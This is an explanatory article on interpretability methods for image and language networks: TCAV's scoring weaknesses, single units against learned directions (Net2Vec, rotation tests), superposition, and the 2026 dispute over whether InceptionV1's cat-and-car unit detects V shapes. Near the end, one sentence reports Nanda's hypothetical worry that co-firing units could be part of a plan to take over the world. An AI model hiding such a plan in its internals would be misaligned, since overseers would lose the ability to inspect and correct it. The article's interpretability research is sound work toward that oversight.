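This ground truth is only approximate. High accuracy without captions shows that a network can classify images from the picture alone, but it might still use the caption when there is one, and TCAV is meant to detect what matters for the images it is given.

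The 50-person test, in which participants using saliency maps did little better than guessing, used two of these networks and two kinds of map. Whenever one kind of map conveyed the right answer, the other did not. The participants saw no TCAV scores, so the test is not evidence that people would understand TCAV better.

The last case was a medical model that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. For grade 4, TCAV scores were high for signs that doctors use to diagnose that grade and low for an irrelevant sign. For grade 1, the score was fairly high for a kind of aneurysm that doctors associate with a more severe grade. Kim and colleagues connect this with the model's tendency to grade mild cases as moderate, and the doctor they consulted wanted the model to give these aneurysms less weight. The connection is weak, because a direction that raises the score for grade 1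 does not by itself make the model predict grade 2.

None of these experiments compared TCAV with single units, although the same calculation works for a CAV and a single unit. They therefore don't show whether the CAV for stripes would have done better than the best stripe unit in the same layer.

### What does the score leave out?

The TCAV score depends only on the signs of the sensitivities, not their sizes. In the invented example, the CAV has a higher score than unit 1 but a lower average sensitivity (0.36 compared with 0.6). Kim and colleagues acknowledge that one could use the sizes instead, and *Concept-based Interpretability*, part of the documentation for the Captum software library, describes both options.

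Ignoring size can make an unimportant concept look important. In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) trained a skin-cancer classifier on shuffled labels, so it had nothing real to learn. Its outputs barely varied from image to image, yet its largest TCAV effect was 83% of the typical value for real melanoma classifiers. The figure was 2% with a method that changed concepts in the images and measured how far the output moved. Adjusting for how much each classifier's outputs varied raised the 2% to 47%, so much of the gap between the methods is a matter of scale.

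Counting signs also makes the score unstable. If an image's sensitivity is 0.01 with one set of random pictures and −0.01 with another, it counts toward the score only the first time, although its sensitivity has barely changed. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, proved that the variance of a CAV falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random pictures. In most of their experiments, however, the variance of the TCAV score levelled off. They attribute this to images with sensitivities at or near zero, whose signs can keep changing however precise the CAV becomes. They recommend dividing the random pictures among several runs and averaging the scores.

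Schnoor and colleagues instead recommend using all the pictures for one CAV and replacing the yes-or-no vote with a gradual one, so that a sensitivity near zero counts as about half a vote. Under their statistical model, this can match the average result of repeated runs with about a third less variance. In the setting they consider most principled, each vote is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive. That is easier to interpret, but it still measures confidence in the sign, not how large the effect is.

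The significance test does not measure how much a concept matters either. Suppose the scores from 500 runs have an average of 0.52 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The standard error is 0.1 / √500 ≈ 0.0045, so the average is more than four standard errors above 0.5. The concept easily passes the test, although it hardly matters. With more runs, even smaller differences become significant.

Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, tested for false alarms using pairs that seemed unrelated, textures with great white sharks and colours with aprons. TCAV with its t-test found a significant effect in every layer they examined, which makes it little use for filtering out unrelated concepts. They proposed a permutation test, which shuffles the concept labels, retrains the vectors and checks how often the retrained vectors produce a score as extreme as the real one.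 For textures and sharks, this reduced TCAV's false alarms from 100% to 60%. Combined with a different measure of sensitivity, it reduced them to 13%, and to zero after a correction for multiple tests. They chose the pairs by intuition, so some of the "false" alarms may be real effects.

Pfau and colleagues also replace the derivative, which describes only an infinitesimal change, with the change in class probability after a step of fixed length. Suppose a later unit computes max(0, a₁ + a₂ − 5) and the zebra score depends on its output. For an image with activations (1, 1), the output and its gradient are both zero, so TCAV does not count the image as sensitive to stripes. But a step of length 10 along the CAV (0.6, 0.8) leads to (7, 9), where the output is 11.

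They compared both measures with the effect of actually changing a concept. They trained a network on images of lymph node tissue in which the cancerous samples had extra contrast, then altered the contrast of test images by 3% and recorded how the predictions changed. In three of the four layers they report, the fixed step correctly identified the more sensitive of two images 83% to 91% of the time, compared with 68% to 70% for TCAV's derivative. In the fourth, TCAV's worst, the fixed step was right 92% of the time and the derivative 45%, slightly worse than guessing.

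The TCAV score can also become uninformative at layers close to the output. If the remaining computation is linear, the gradient is the same for every image, so a given CAV raises the class score either for all of them or for none, and the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. When Rahman and colleagues ran Captum's version with its default settings, 95.8% of the scores were exactly 0 or 1.

TCAV also does not show what would happen if the concept were absent. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019) measures this by changing the concept in the image and comparing the outputs, and criticises TCAV for relying only on correlations. This criticism is fair for the CAV, because the linear classifier learns it from examples in which stripes may occur together with other things, but it is too strong for the derivative, which describes how the model's output responds to a change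 in its activations.

Rahman and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice. They trained 16 classifiers, each to detect one known feature of skin lesions, such as pigmentation, and checked which methods could identify that feature. A method that used an image generator to vary one feature at a time succeeded for all 16. TCAV succeeded for 11, failing for all four vision transformers and one ResNet-50. TCAV's ranking of concepts also changed a lot when they retrained the same kind of network from a different random start. The average correlation between its rankings was 0.32, compared with 0.88 for the image-generator method. The same automatic labeller supplied the labels for the classifiers and the concepts for both methods, which should have made the test easier for both.

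## Does one unit carry a concept, or does it take many?

Bau and colleagues looked for concepts in single units, and Kim and colleagues looked for them in directions, but neither group compared the two. Fong and Vedaldi (2018) made that comparison in *Net2Vec*, using Broden, the labelled images from Network Dissection. They expected single units to fall short, because a network may need far more concepts to interpret a complex scene than a layer usually has units. For example, AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer has 256 units, while Broden alone labels 1,197 concepts.

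### One filter against a weighted vote

Fong and Vedaldi, who call units filters, mostly examined an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. Their first task was segmentation, which means outlining the concept in an image. For a single filter *k*, they kept Network Dissection's threshold T_k, which the filter exceeds at 0.5% of all positions, and marked the positions where its activation A_k(x) was higher:

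M_k(x) = S(A_k(x) > T_k)

S enlarges the result to the size of the label mask. For each concept, they picked the filter with the highest IoU on training images and reported its IoU on separate validation images. Bau and colleagues had picked and scored units on the same images.

To combine filters, Fong and Vedaldi learned a weight w_k for each one:

M(x; w) = σ(Σ w_k · 1(A_k(x) > T_k))

The term 1(A_k(x) > T_k) equals 1 where the filter exceeds its threshold and 0 elsewhere, so the sum adds up the weights of the active filters. The function σ maps this sum to a number between 0 and 1, and a position counts as part of the concept if that number is above ½, meaning the sum is positive. Suppose the weights for "dog" are 2 for a muzzle filter, 1 for a fur filter and −1.5 for a grass filter. A position where only the fur and grass filters are active has a sum of −0.5, so it doesn't count as dog.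 If the muzzle and grass filters are active instead, the sum is 0.5 and the position does count.

This combination uses only whether each filter exceeds its threshold, not by how much, so it is not quite a direction in activation space. Fong and Vedaldi computed both scores only on images that contain the concept, so activations in other images don't lower either score. The scores are therefore not comparable with Network Dissection's.

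The second task was classification, which means deciding whether the concept appears anywhere in the image:

f(x) = σ(b + Σ w_k · ā_k(x))

Here ā_k(x) is the filter's average activation over all positions. The classifier is an ordinary linear probe, and its weights form a direction. Half of the test images showed the concept, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

### How often does the combination win?

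The table gives the share of concepts for which the combination did at least as well as the best single filter on validation images.

| Layer | Segmentation | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 91.6% | 87.8% |
| conv2 | 86.8% | 90.2% |
| conv3 | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| conv4 | 82.3% | 87.9% |
| conv5 | 75.7% | 88.1% |

Even for simple concepts such as colours, combinations of filters scored up to four times as high as single filters. Across several networks trained with human labels, combinations scored two to four times as high. These multiples must refer to segmentation, since accuracy cannot quadruple from about 50%.

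In networks trained without human labels, for example with ambient sound as the training signal, the gain was five- to sixfold. Fong and Vedaldi infer that these networks spread concepts over more filters. That may be right, but the ratio could also be large because the starting score was low. A fivefold rise from 0.02 to 0.10 is smaller in absolute terms than a threefold rise from 0.10 to 0.30. A low starting score is likely, since Bau and colleagues had already found few object detectors in networks of this kind.

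The segmentation test also disadvantages single filters because their fixed firing rate limits their scores on large concepts, while many filters combined can mark a much larger area. Fong and Vedaldi found that the best filter for a concept had an IoU of zero on many individual images, often because no position reached the threshold. They take this as a sign that the filter does not respond strongly and consistently to the concept. A lower threshold might have raised the IoU on some of those images, so part of the gap between single and combined filters may come from the threshold rather than from how the network represents the concept.

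In classification, the single filter was the one with the largest weight in the full combination, and its weight and constant were then relearned. That filter may not be the most accurate one by itself, because its weight depends on what the other filters contribute. Searching all the filters might have found a better one for some concepts.

Combinations of filters did worse than the best single filter mainly when examples were scarce. In segmentation, most of the concepts on which they did worse either had between 10 and 100 training images or covered less than 1% of the image on average. In conv5 classification, they did worse on 133 concepts, of which 103 had at most 20 positive training images. Overfitting would produce this pattern, since learning 256 weights takes much more data than choosing one of 256 filters. For a rare concept, the best single unit may be the better detector in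 practice.

### The same comparison in newer networks

Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023), in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, compared single filters with combinations of filters in six later networks, three of which were vision transformers or included transformer layers. They used 19 concepts from the MS COCO photograph collection, all of them people, vehicles or animals. Their combinations apply weights to the activations instead of to yes-or-no votes, so each is a true direction. The table shows the average IoU in the last layer tested in each network.

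| Network | One filter | 16 filters | All filters | Separate vector for each image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| MobileNetV3 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| EfficientNet | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| DETR | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| ViT | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| SWIN | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

In every network, using all filters scored more than twice as high as using a single filter. The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Mikriukov and colleagues marked every position where the single filter's activation was even weakly positive, so they may have marked too much of each image. For the 16-filter version, they kept the 16 largest contributors and set the other weights to zero, whereas Fong and Vedaldi learned new weights for the filters they kept. The 16-filter scores are therefore probably too low. Mikriukov and colleagues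 also do not report using separate test images for these three methods. Scoring the methods on their training images would favour the all-filter version, which has the most weights to fit.

They mainly wanted to know whether even one direction is enough to represent a concept. For each image, they fitted a separate vector that distinguishes the concept from that image's background, then grouped similar vectors. In the two object detectors, YOLOv5 and DETR, the vectors for "car" formed groups for near, middle-distance and distant cars. In the four classifiers, they found only the near and middle-distance groups. Vectors for "truck" mixed with those for cars and buses, partly because the label covers vans, pickups and semi-trailers.

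The loss from using one direction can be better estimated by comparing it with the average vector of the best-matching group. The last column of the table does not measure this loss, because each of its vectors was fitted and scored on the same image. In the last layers, the group averages scored higher than the single fitted direction in three networks and lower in the other three. A concept can therefore have distinct subgroups in activation space, and one well-chosen direction can still cover them about as well as the group averages do.

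### How many filters does a concept take?

Fong and Vedaldi estimated how many filters it takes to represent a concept. They ranked the conv5 filters by the size of their weights, kept the top few, learned new weights for those and measured performance as they kept more. Segmentation performance peaked at 8 filters for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Classification performance levelled off by about 50 filters for most categories, although for scenes it was close to its best with about 15.

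The low figures for parts and materials do not necessarily mean that these concepts need only a few filters. Performance fell when more filters were added, which should not happen if training could set the extra weights to zero. Fong and Vedaldi attribute the drop to unstable training on concepts that are hard to outline. The figure of 128 for colours may be too high, because colours cover large areas and each filter is limited to 0.5% of positions, so it takes many filters to cover a blue sky.

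The answer therefore depends on the task as well as the concept. The direction does too, so a layer has no single "dog direction" that applies to every task. In the space of segmentation weights, the concepts nearest to "dog" were "cat" and "horse", which are similar animals, while in the space of classification weights they were "muzzle" and "paw", which are parts of a dog. This makes sense because a muzzle is good evidence that an image contains a dog but does not show where the rest of the dog is.

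Vectors still have the advantage of allowing comparisons like these, since two concepts with different best filters may be closely related in a way that can't be seen from the filter numbers. Fong and Vedaldi also added and subtracted concept vectors. "Grass" plus "blue" minus "green" came closest to "sky", though the cosine similarity was only 0.17, where 1 would mean the same direction.

### Does better detection mean the concept is spread out?

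A combination of units should detect a concept at least as well as any single unit, given enough data and good training, because it can put all its weight on one unit. Better detection by a combination therefore doesn't by itself show that networks store most concepts across many units. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) makes a similar point about a physics model. A probe learns from the concept's labels and can combine all 256 dimensions of the representation, so it should outperform any single feature learned without labels.

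In conv1, combinations of filters matched or beat the best single filter for 91.6% of concepts, the highest share of any layer in segmentation. Yet Bau and colleagues found almost no object detectors in that layer. A weighted combination of colour and edge filters can outline a horse slightly better than one such filter can, but that is poor evidence that conv1 represents horses. The absolute scores are more informative. For most categories they rose with depth, as expected if later layers make the concepts easier to recover.

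A probe can score highly even if the network never adds the units up as the probe does. Suppose a layer has separate units for muzzles, floppy ears and curly fur. The next layer could use the first two to recognise beagles and the first and third to recognise poodles, without computing anything that corresponds to "dog". A probe for "dog" would give all three units positive weights and detect dogs better than any one of them, but the network would not use the resulting direction. *Probing the Probes* (2025) describes a related risk of confirmation bias, in which users who train a probe for a concept are too confident that the probe has captured it.

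Fong and Vedaldi also found some support for looking at single units. They checked whether filters that outline a concept well on their own also get larger positive weights in the combination. The correlation was statistically significant for 82% of concepts in conv5 and 47% in conv1. So the combination often relies on the same filters that Network Dissection would pick out.

These percentages count concepts and do not measure how strong the correlations were. With 256 filters, a correlation of about 0.16 is enough to reach their significance level of 0.01. Conv1 in their AlexNet has only 64 filters and needs a correlation of about 0.32, so some of the increase with depth may reflect layer size.

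Researchers also have a practical reason to keep studying units. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) argues that units are the only components they can follow from one stage of training to the next without training a second model. A unit keeps its place in the network as its weights change, but researchers have to find a learned direction again or reuse one from an earlier stage, when it may have represented a different concept.

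### How many concepts share a filter?

Fong and Vedaldi also counted how many concepts each filter was the best single filter for. About 15% of conv1 filters were the best for at least 20 concepts in segmentation and at least 30 in classification. Several filters in later layers also reached those numbers, but many filters were not the best for any concept.

Some sharing is unavoidable in this count because conv1 has 64 filters for 682 concepts to segment. The average filter must be the best for 10.7 concepts, even if it detects none of them well. The concepts that share a filter may also be related. Conv5 filter 66 did well on sheep, horses and cows, and Fong and Vedaldi suggest that it detects the torsos of such animals. Broden has a label for each animal but none for this shared feature, so one fairly specific detector is listed under three concepts.

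A more direct way to study this is to start with the unit and ask which concepts predict its activation. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) describe each unit as a weighted sum of concepts, such as

s(x) = w₁ · P(dog | x) + w₂ · P(pet | x)

where P(dog | x) is the probability that image x shows a dog. This is a linear probe in reverse, because it predicts a unit from concepts instead of a concept from units. The probabilities come either from labels or from SigLIP, a model that matches images with text. A search then adds one concept at a time, up to ten, and stops when the next one would raise the correlation with the unit's real activations by less than 0.02.

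With SigLIP, the average explanation had 4.7 concepts for units near the end of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and 6.1 for a VGG-16 trained on a smaller dataset. The averages for two vision transformers were only 1.8 and 1.5. Oikarinen and Weng think many of the transformer units are either easy to describe with one concept or so hard to describe that adding concepts does not help. The search stops early in both cases, so a short explanation does not always mean that a unit responds to only one concept.

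For ResNet-50, the predicted and real activations had an average correlation of 0.38 on images held out from the search, compared with 0.12 for Network Dissection's labels and 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect's. Some of the advantage comes from using two different versions of SigLIP, one to write the explanations and the other to test them. When the researchers tested with a CLIP model, the correlation fell to 0.30, still the highest.

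They also replaced each unit's activations with the predicted ones and measured how much the network's loss changed. On a scale where 0 is no better than always using the unit's average activation and 1 is perfect, the weighted sums scored 0.07 and Network Dissection's labels scored less than 0.02. Several concepts describe a unit better than one does, but they still miss most of the unit's effect on the network's output.

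### Strong and weak activations

Many descriptions of units come from the images that activate them most strongly. Oikarinen and Weng tested whether those images account for most of a unit's influence. They set each ResNet-50 unit to zero in turn and measured how accuracy and loss changed on every image. The top 0.2% of images by activation accounted for only 1.5% of a unit's total effect on average, and the top 10% for 31%. Highly activating images matter more than typical ones, but most of the effect comes from images with lower activations.

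A unit's weaker activations can also correspond to a different concept than its strongest ones. One ResNet-50 unit responds to snow and skiing at its highest activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. Someone who looked only at its top images would call it a snow detector and miss its response to dog-like animals.

The highest activations may, however, be the most useful for detecting a concept along a direction. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) scored image-patch tokens in transformers by taking the dot product of each token's activations with a concept vector. In a photograph of a dog reflected in a car mirror, tokens on the dog scored fairly high for "person", while many tokens on the car scored no higher for "car" than the background did. Even in the best layer, only about 40% of the tokens that belonged to a concept scored above nearly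 all of the tokens from images without it.

Most images that contained the concept had at least one token with a very high score. Goldberg and colleagues therefore checked only whether the highest-scoring token in each image passed a threshold. On MS COCO, with linear probes on a Llama model that accepts images, this gave an F1 score of 0.83, where 1 is perfect. Averaging over all tokens gave 0.67, and asking the model directly whether the concept was present gave 0.69. Detection usually worked best when the threshold admitted only the top 5% to 10% of the concept's own tokens, because lower thresholds produced too many false positives. The choice of threshold made little difference for directions from sparse autoencoders, which learn features without labels.

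They trace the pattern to attention, the step in which a transformer's tokens exchange information. Some attention heads, the components that carry out this step, both read and write along the concept vector. In a simplified model of such a head, the gap Δ between two tokens' scores grows at each layer:

Δ_new = (1 + λγV) · Δ

Here λ and γ are positive numbers for how strongly the head writes and reads along the vector, and V is an average of how much the scores vary among the tokens the head attends to. When a few scores are already much higher than the rest, the gaps near the top grow fastest. With enough layers, attention would concentrate on the most extreme tokens and the top scores would become relatively similar again, but real models usually have too few layers for that to happen. To check this, Goldberg and colleagues disabled heads of this kind, which shrank the gap between the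 top scores and the rest more than disabling random heads did. They do not explain where the first high scores come from.

Their result is compatible with Oikarinen and Weng's, because the best evidence that a concept is present may not be what affects the output most. It also suggests a weakness in Fong and Vedaldi's classification test, which averaged each filter's response over the whole image and so could have diluted a strong local response. Taking the maximum instead might help single filters and combinations by different amounts. Goldberg and colleagues tested only directions, so we can't tell from their experiments whether this would narrow the gap between single filters and combinations.

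## Are single neurons special, or would any direction look meaningful?

Network Dissection looks for concepts in a layer's individual units, which makes sense only if units are better places to look than other directions. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues cast doubt on this. They collected the images that most strongly activated a single unit of an image classifier, then the images that scored highest along a random direction, which combines all the units with random weights. The images in the second set seemed to have as much in common with each other as those in the first. They concluded that meaning lies in the activation space as a whole and not in its individual axes. If they were right, a unit would get the label "lamp" only because the researcher chose to examine units, and a random direction would be as likely to get a label.

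### What happens when the axes turn

Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating a layer's axes and running Network Dissection again. A rotation changes the numbers that describe each image but loses no information, because turning the axes back recovers the original numbers. For example, suppose a layer has one unit for dogs, with reading a₁, and one for cars, with reading a₂. After a 45-degree rotation, the new readings are (a₁ + a₂)/√2 and (a₂ − a₁)/√2.

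| Photograph | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Rotated axis 1 | Rotated axis 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 4 | 0 | 2.8 | −2.8 |
| Car | 0 | 4 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Dog and car | 4 | 4 | 5.7 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The original two axes were good detectors, but the rotated ones are poor. The first rotated axis has the same value for a dog as for a car. The second is high for a car alone, but zero for a photograph with both or neither.

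A rotation can also create a detector. If one unit in a layer responds to zebras and another to striped shirts, rotating their axes by 45 degrees may produce an axis that responds to stripes. If concepts lie in most directions, a random rotation should replace some detectors with others and leave the total about the same, whereas the total should fall if training aligns concepts with units.

Bau and colleagues took the 256 units in the fifth convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes and applied a rotation Q chosen uniformly at random. The rotated axes detected 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original units, even though the rotated layer is just as useful for classification. If f(x) is the layer's output and g is the rest of the network, the rotated output is r = Qf(x), and a network that computes g(Qᵀr) gives the same answers as the original because Qᵀ undoes the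 rotation.

They also rotated the axes gradually. Any rotation in 256 dimensions consists of turns in 128 separate planes, and the partial rotation Q^α makes each turn a fraction α of its full size. The number of detected concepts fell as α increased from 0 (the original units) to 1 (the full rotation). This decline would be expected if the concepts lie near the units' own axes, since a slightly turned axis still depends mostly on its original unit.

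The experiment is strong evidence against the idea that all directions are alike, at least in this layer of this network. It does not quite contradict what Szegedy and colleagues saw. They judged by eye whether the top few images had something in common, whereas Network Dissection measures whether strong activations outline a labelled concept across the whole dataset. A few images can look alike even if the direction is a poor detector, as Gale and colleagues found for units. The count after rotation was still a fifth of the original, so some random directions do pass Network Dissection's lenient test.

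### Why training might favour the units

Convolutional networks usually replace negative activations with zero, one unit at a time. This step can destroy information when two features share units. Suppose a layer has to pass on the strength of a dog feature, *d*, and of a car feature, *c*. It could give each feature its own unit, or it could store *d* + *c* in unit 1 and *d* − *c* in unit 2. Both arrangements hold the same information at first, but if *c* is larger than *d*, unit 2 is set to zero and later layers can't recover the two strengths from the sum in unit 1.

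| Picture | Separate units | Shared units, before | Shared units, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car only (d = 0, c = 2) | (0, 2) | (2, −2) | (2, 0) |
| Dog and car (d = 1, c = 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |

Later layers can tell the two pictures apart if the features have separate units, but not if they share units. If telling them apart helps the network classify images, training should tend to move each feature towards its own unit.

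This pressure is not absolute, because a network can avoid the loss by adding a constant that keeps the shared values positive, and the loss matters little if the two pictures rarely occur. The argument also fails where no such step follows, because the next layer's weights can then compensate for any rotation.

### Random directions are easy to beat

The rotation experiment compares units with random directions, not with directions fitted to a concept. In a space with 256 axes, a random direction is a very weak baseline. Suppose the ideal direction for "dog" has equal weights on four units and zero on the other 252. Each of the four units has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with it. A random direction typically has a similarity of about 0.06, and even the best of 256 random directions usually stays below 0.2. A linear probe with enough training images could learn a direction with a similarity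 close to 1.

In this example, the units would do much better than a random rotation but worse than the probe. Published experiments show the same pattern. Bau and colleagues found that units detect far more concepts than random directions do, and Fong and Vedaldi found that a learned combination outlines most concepts at least as well as the best single unit. Both results can hold in the same layer, so a unit may be the best place to start looking for a concept even if a combination of units describes its location better.

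Learned directions can also capture features that no single unit does. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) applied sparse autoencoders, which learn directions without concept labels, to the early layers of InceptionV1, a closely studied version of GoogLeNet. The model has units that detect curves at different orientations, but some orientations are missing. The learned directions included detectors for some of the missing orientations. They also split some units that seemed to have several meanings into narrower features.

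The missing curves do not prove that the network has hidden features, because a detector for an orientation halfway between those of two existing units could be just the average of the two. The split units are more relevant, but they are also ambiguous. A method designed to find narrow features may split a unit that detects one broad thing as readily as a unit that detects two separate things.

### The cat and car unit

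InceptionV1 also contains a unit that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, called 4e:55 after its layer and its number in that layer. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues presented it in 2020 as an example of a unit that responds to unrelated things. Their description, which *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* quotes, also lists cat legs.

Superposition offers an explanation if features with overlapping directions seldom occur together. In *the shape of thoughts*, the blogger dipamp gives the smallest case, a layer with two units that stores three features along directions 120 degrees apart. Feature A has the direction (1, 0), B has (−0.5, 0.87) and C has (−0.5, −0.87). Later layers recover each feature by projecting the activations onto its direction.

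| Features present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If only one feature is present, its reading is 1 and the others are negative, so replacing negative readings with zero gives the correct answer. If A and B occur together, each reading falls to half its proper size, and if all three occur, every reading is zero. When each feature appears independently in 1% of images, about 2% of the images with A also contain B or C, so the network can represent a third feature with occasional errors.

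Unit 1 is confusing to examine by itself because it has the same value, −0.5, for B and for C, which may have nothing in common. The example requires units that can go negative. If the layer set negative activations to zero, C would become (0, 0) and vanish. Layers that do this can still overlap features, but they have fewer directions available.

Mixed units alone do not show that superposition has occurred. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, separates the observation that a unit seems to respond to unrelated things from superposition, which is one explanation for it. In the rotated dog and car layer, for instance, the first axis responds to both animals and vehicles, although the layer has only two features and two axes. The discussion of the post also raises the possibility that the unit tracks a single thing the observer does not recognise.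 Someone who had never heard of entropy, a measure of disorder in physics, might see a unit whose activation rises both when a gas gets warmer and when two gases mix, and conclude that it has two unrelated meanings.

### Does 4e:55 detect a V?

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, Cammarata argued that he and his colleagues had made this kind of mistake. He looked again at the images that activate 4e:55 and proposed that they share a V shape, which appears in both a cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle. This would also explain why the corners of pool tables activate the unit. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* gives a bullet train's nose as another example. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* adds V-shaped flames and reports that rounded shapes push the activation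 the other way.

The most useful evidence here is that the unit fires for flames and pool tables, which would be unexpected if it just combined cats and cars. The dobermann's face, which does not activate the unit, is less informative because people could disagree about whether such a narrow face is pointed. Cat legs are also hard to interpret because people can find a V between two legs, as they can in a great many photographs.

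Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October. According to Head Topics, the new version makes clear that 4e:55 still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common. The two sides are therefore closer than the first headlines suggested, since they agree on many of the images that activate the unit but disagree about why those images activate it.

Cammarata claims more broadly that most units have one central function, often with related offshoots. He attributes the offshoots to recursive generalisation, in which a unit comes to detect things that resemble what it already detects, and then things that resemble those, as training proceeds. His clearest example comes from a language model, where a neuron for the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

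Cammarata also reinterprets the circuit that first suggested superposition. In InceptionV1, a car feature appears to spread from one unit into several dog units in the next layer. In 2020, the researchers took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature among the dog units so that later units could recover it. Cammarata reports that no later unit reads that combination, and he knows of no second published circuit of the same form. In passages of the essay quoted in a review by Zvi Mowshowitz, he also reports finding more than a hundred units in InceptionV1 that detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. Such units would explain why a car feature feeds into what look like dog units.

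Almost none of the units in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. Cammarata trained a version with the same size and training data but later improvements to the architecture, and found that 99% to 100% of its last-layer units were easy to interpret. He attributes the original problem to poor learning in the deep layers, which weak interpretability tools made look worse. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller networks, a single unit covered many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate units for particular kinds.

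If a shortage of units makes a network pack unrelated features together, the smallest networks should have the most arbitrary mixtures. Cammarata found broader categories instead, which is better evidence against superposition than the V shape. But the retrained networks are different from the original, so their clean units do not show that the original had no superposition. He also retrained the original design and followed the least readable units he could find. He reports that they spread into neighbouring concepts, which fits his account if we accept his judgement of which concepts are neighbouring.

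### How loose is "one job"?

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the essay interesting but thinks its definition of a single-meaning unit is too loose. IBTimes UK reports that several of Cammarata's examples still look polysemantic to Nanda.

Cammarata's wording, as Mowshowitz quotes it, gives this objection some force. If a neuron has two or three meanings, Cammarata suggests counting them as a single group because the network treats them as similar. That may be true, but it makes the claim hard to refute, since almost any two things resemble each other in some way, and a chain of small resemblances can connect things that otherwise have nothing in common. For example, one could connect the seemingly unrelated snow and dog-like animals in Oikarinen and Weng's ResNet-50 unit through sled dogs, but that wouldn't be evidence that the network uses this link.

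It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and dismiss a meaningful unit. Someone who saw only the formula for Mu and Andreas's vertical-rail unit would have taken it for a random mixture. Cammarata is right that whether a unit is called polysemantic depends partly on the observer. He lists bad tools and bad explanations among the possible causes, along with bad learning, recursive generalisation and superposition.

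Other critics doubt that readable units would solve much. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University regards the essay as little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the leading models. Hindustan Times describes Nanda's concern that a unit for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a unit for socks. The example is fanciful, but even if every unit had one clear meaning, the network could still use directions that combine units for something that none of them represents alone.

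In language models, where most recent work has been done, the evidence for single neurons is stronger but still mixed. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in Qwen3-32B have one main role, 7% have two related roles, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He says these figures depend on how weak activations are treated and what counts as one thing. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons give as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders do. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a post from Anthropic, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Goodfire's own follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), is more guarded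 than the essay, concluding that most neurons have one dominant role but some are genuinely polysemantic.

### What would tell one broad concept from several packed ones?

A common theme in a unit's top images doesn't show that the unit detects that theme, because researchers choose the theme after seeing the images. A better test is to write down the theme first, then make new images that show the theme and the objects separately. For 4e:55, a researcher could test for V shapes by rounding off the outlines in images of cats and cars, and by finding images that contain V shapes but no cats or cars.

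| New picture | Prediction if the unit detects V shapes | Prediction if it packs cats and cars |
|---|---|---|
| Cat's face or car's front, unchanged | High | High |
| The same cat or car with a rounded outline | Low | High |
| V-shaped flame or pool-table corner | High | Low |
| Round object that is neither cat nor car | Low | Low |

The second and third rows distinguish between the explanations. The known responses to flames and pool tables support the V shape in the third row, but the size of the response also matters. If a bare V produced a tenth of the activation that a cat does, "V shape" would describe only a small part of what the unit detects. If rounding off a cat's outline removed only half of the activation, the unit would be responding to both the V and something else about cats. The wording of the 30 October revision is consistent with such a result.

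The unit's inputs would provide a second check. A detector for one shape should get most of its activation from the same earlier units, such as those for slanted edges, whether the picture shows a cat or a car. A packed unit should have separate sets of inputs, perhaps eyes and fur for cats and windscreens and headlights for cars. Tigges and colleagues do something similar in a language model, tracing which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouping its activations by role. A single group of inputs would be hard to reconcile with superposition. Two groups would not prove it, since a unit could learn a cat version and a car version of the same shape.

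Retraining could also separate the two accounts. Under superposition, a network has many almost equally good ways to pack its features, so which ones share a unit is largely arbitrary. Across twenty training runs of the same network from random starts, cats should then share a unit with cars in some runs and with boats or lamps in others. If cats and cars kept ending up together, along with flames and pool tables, a common shape would be the more likely reason.

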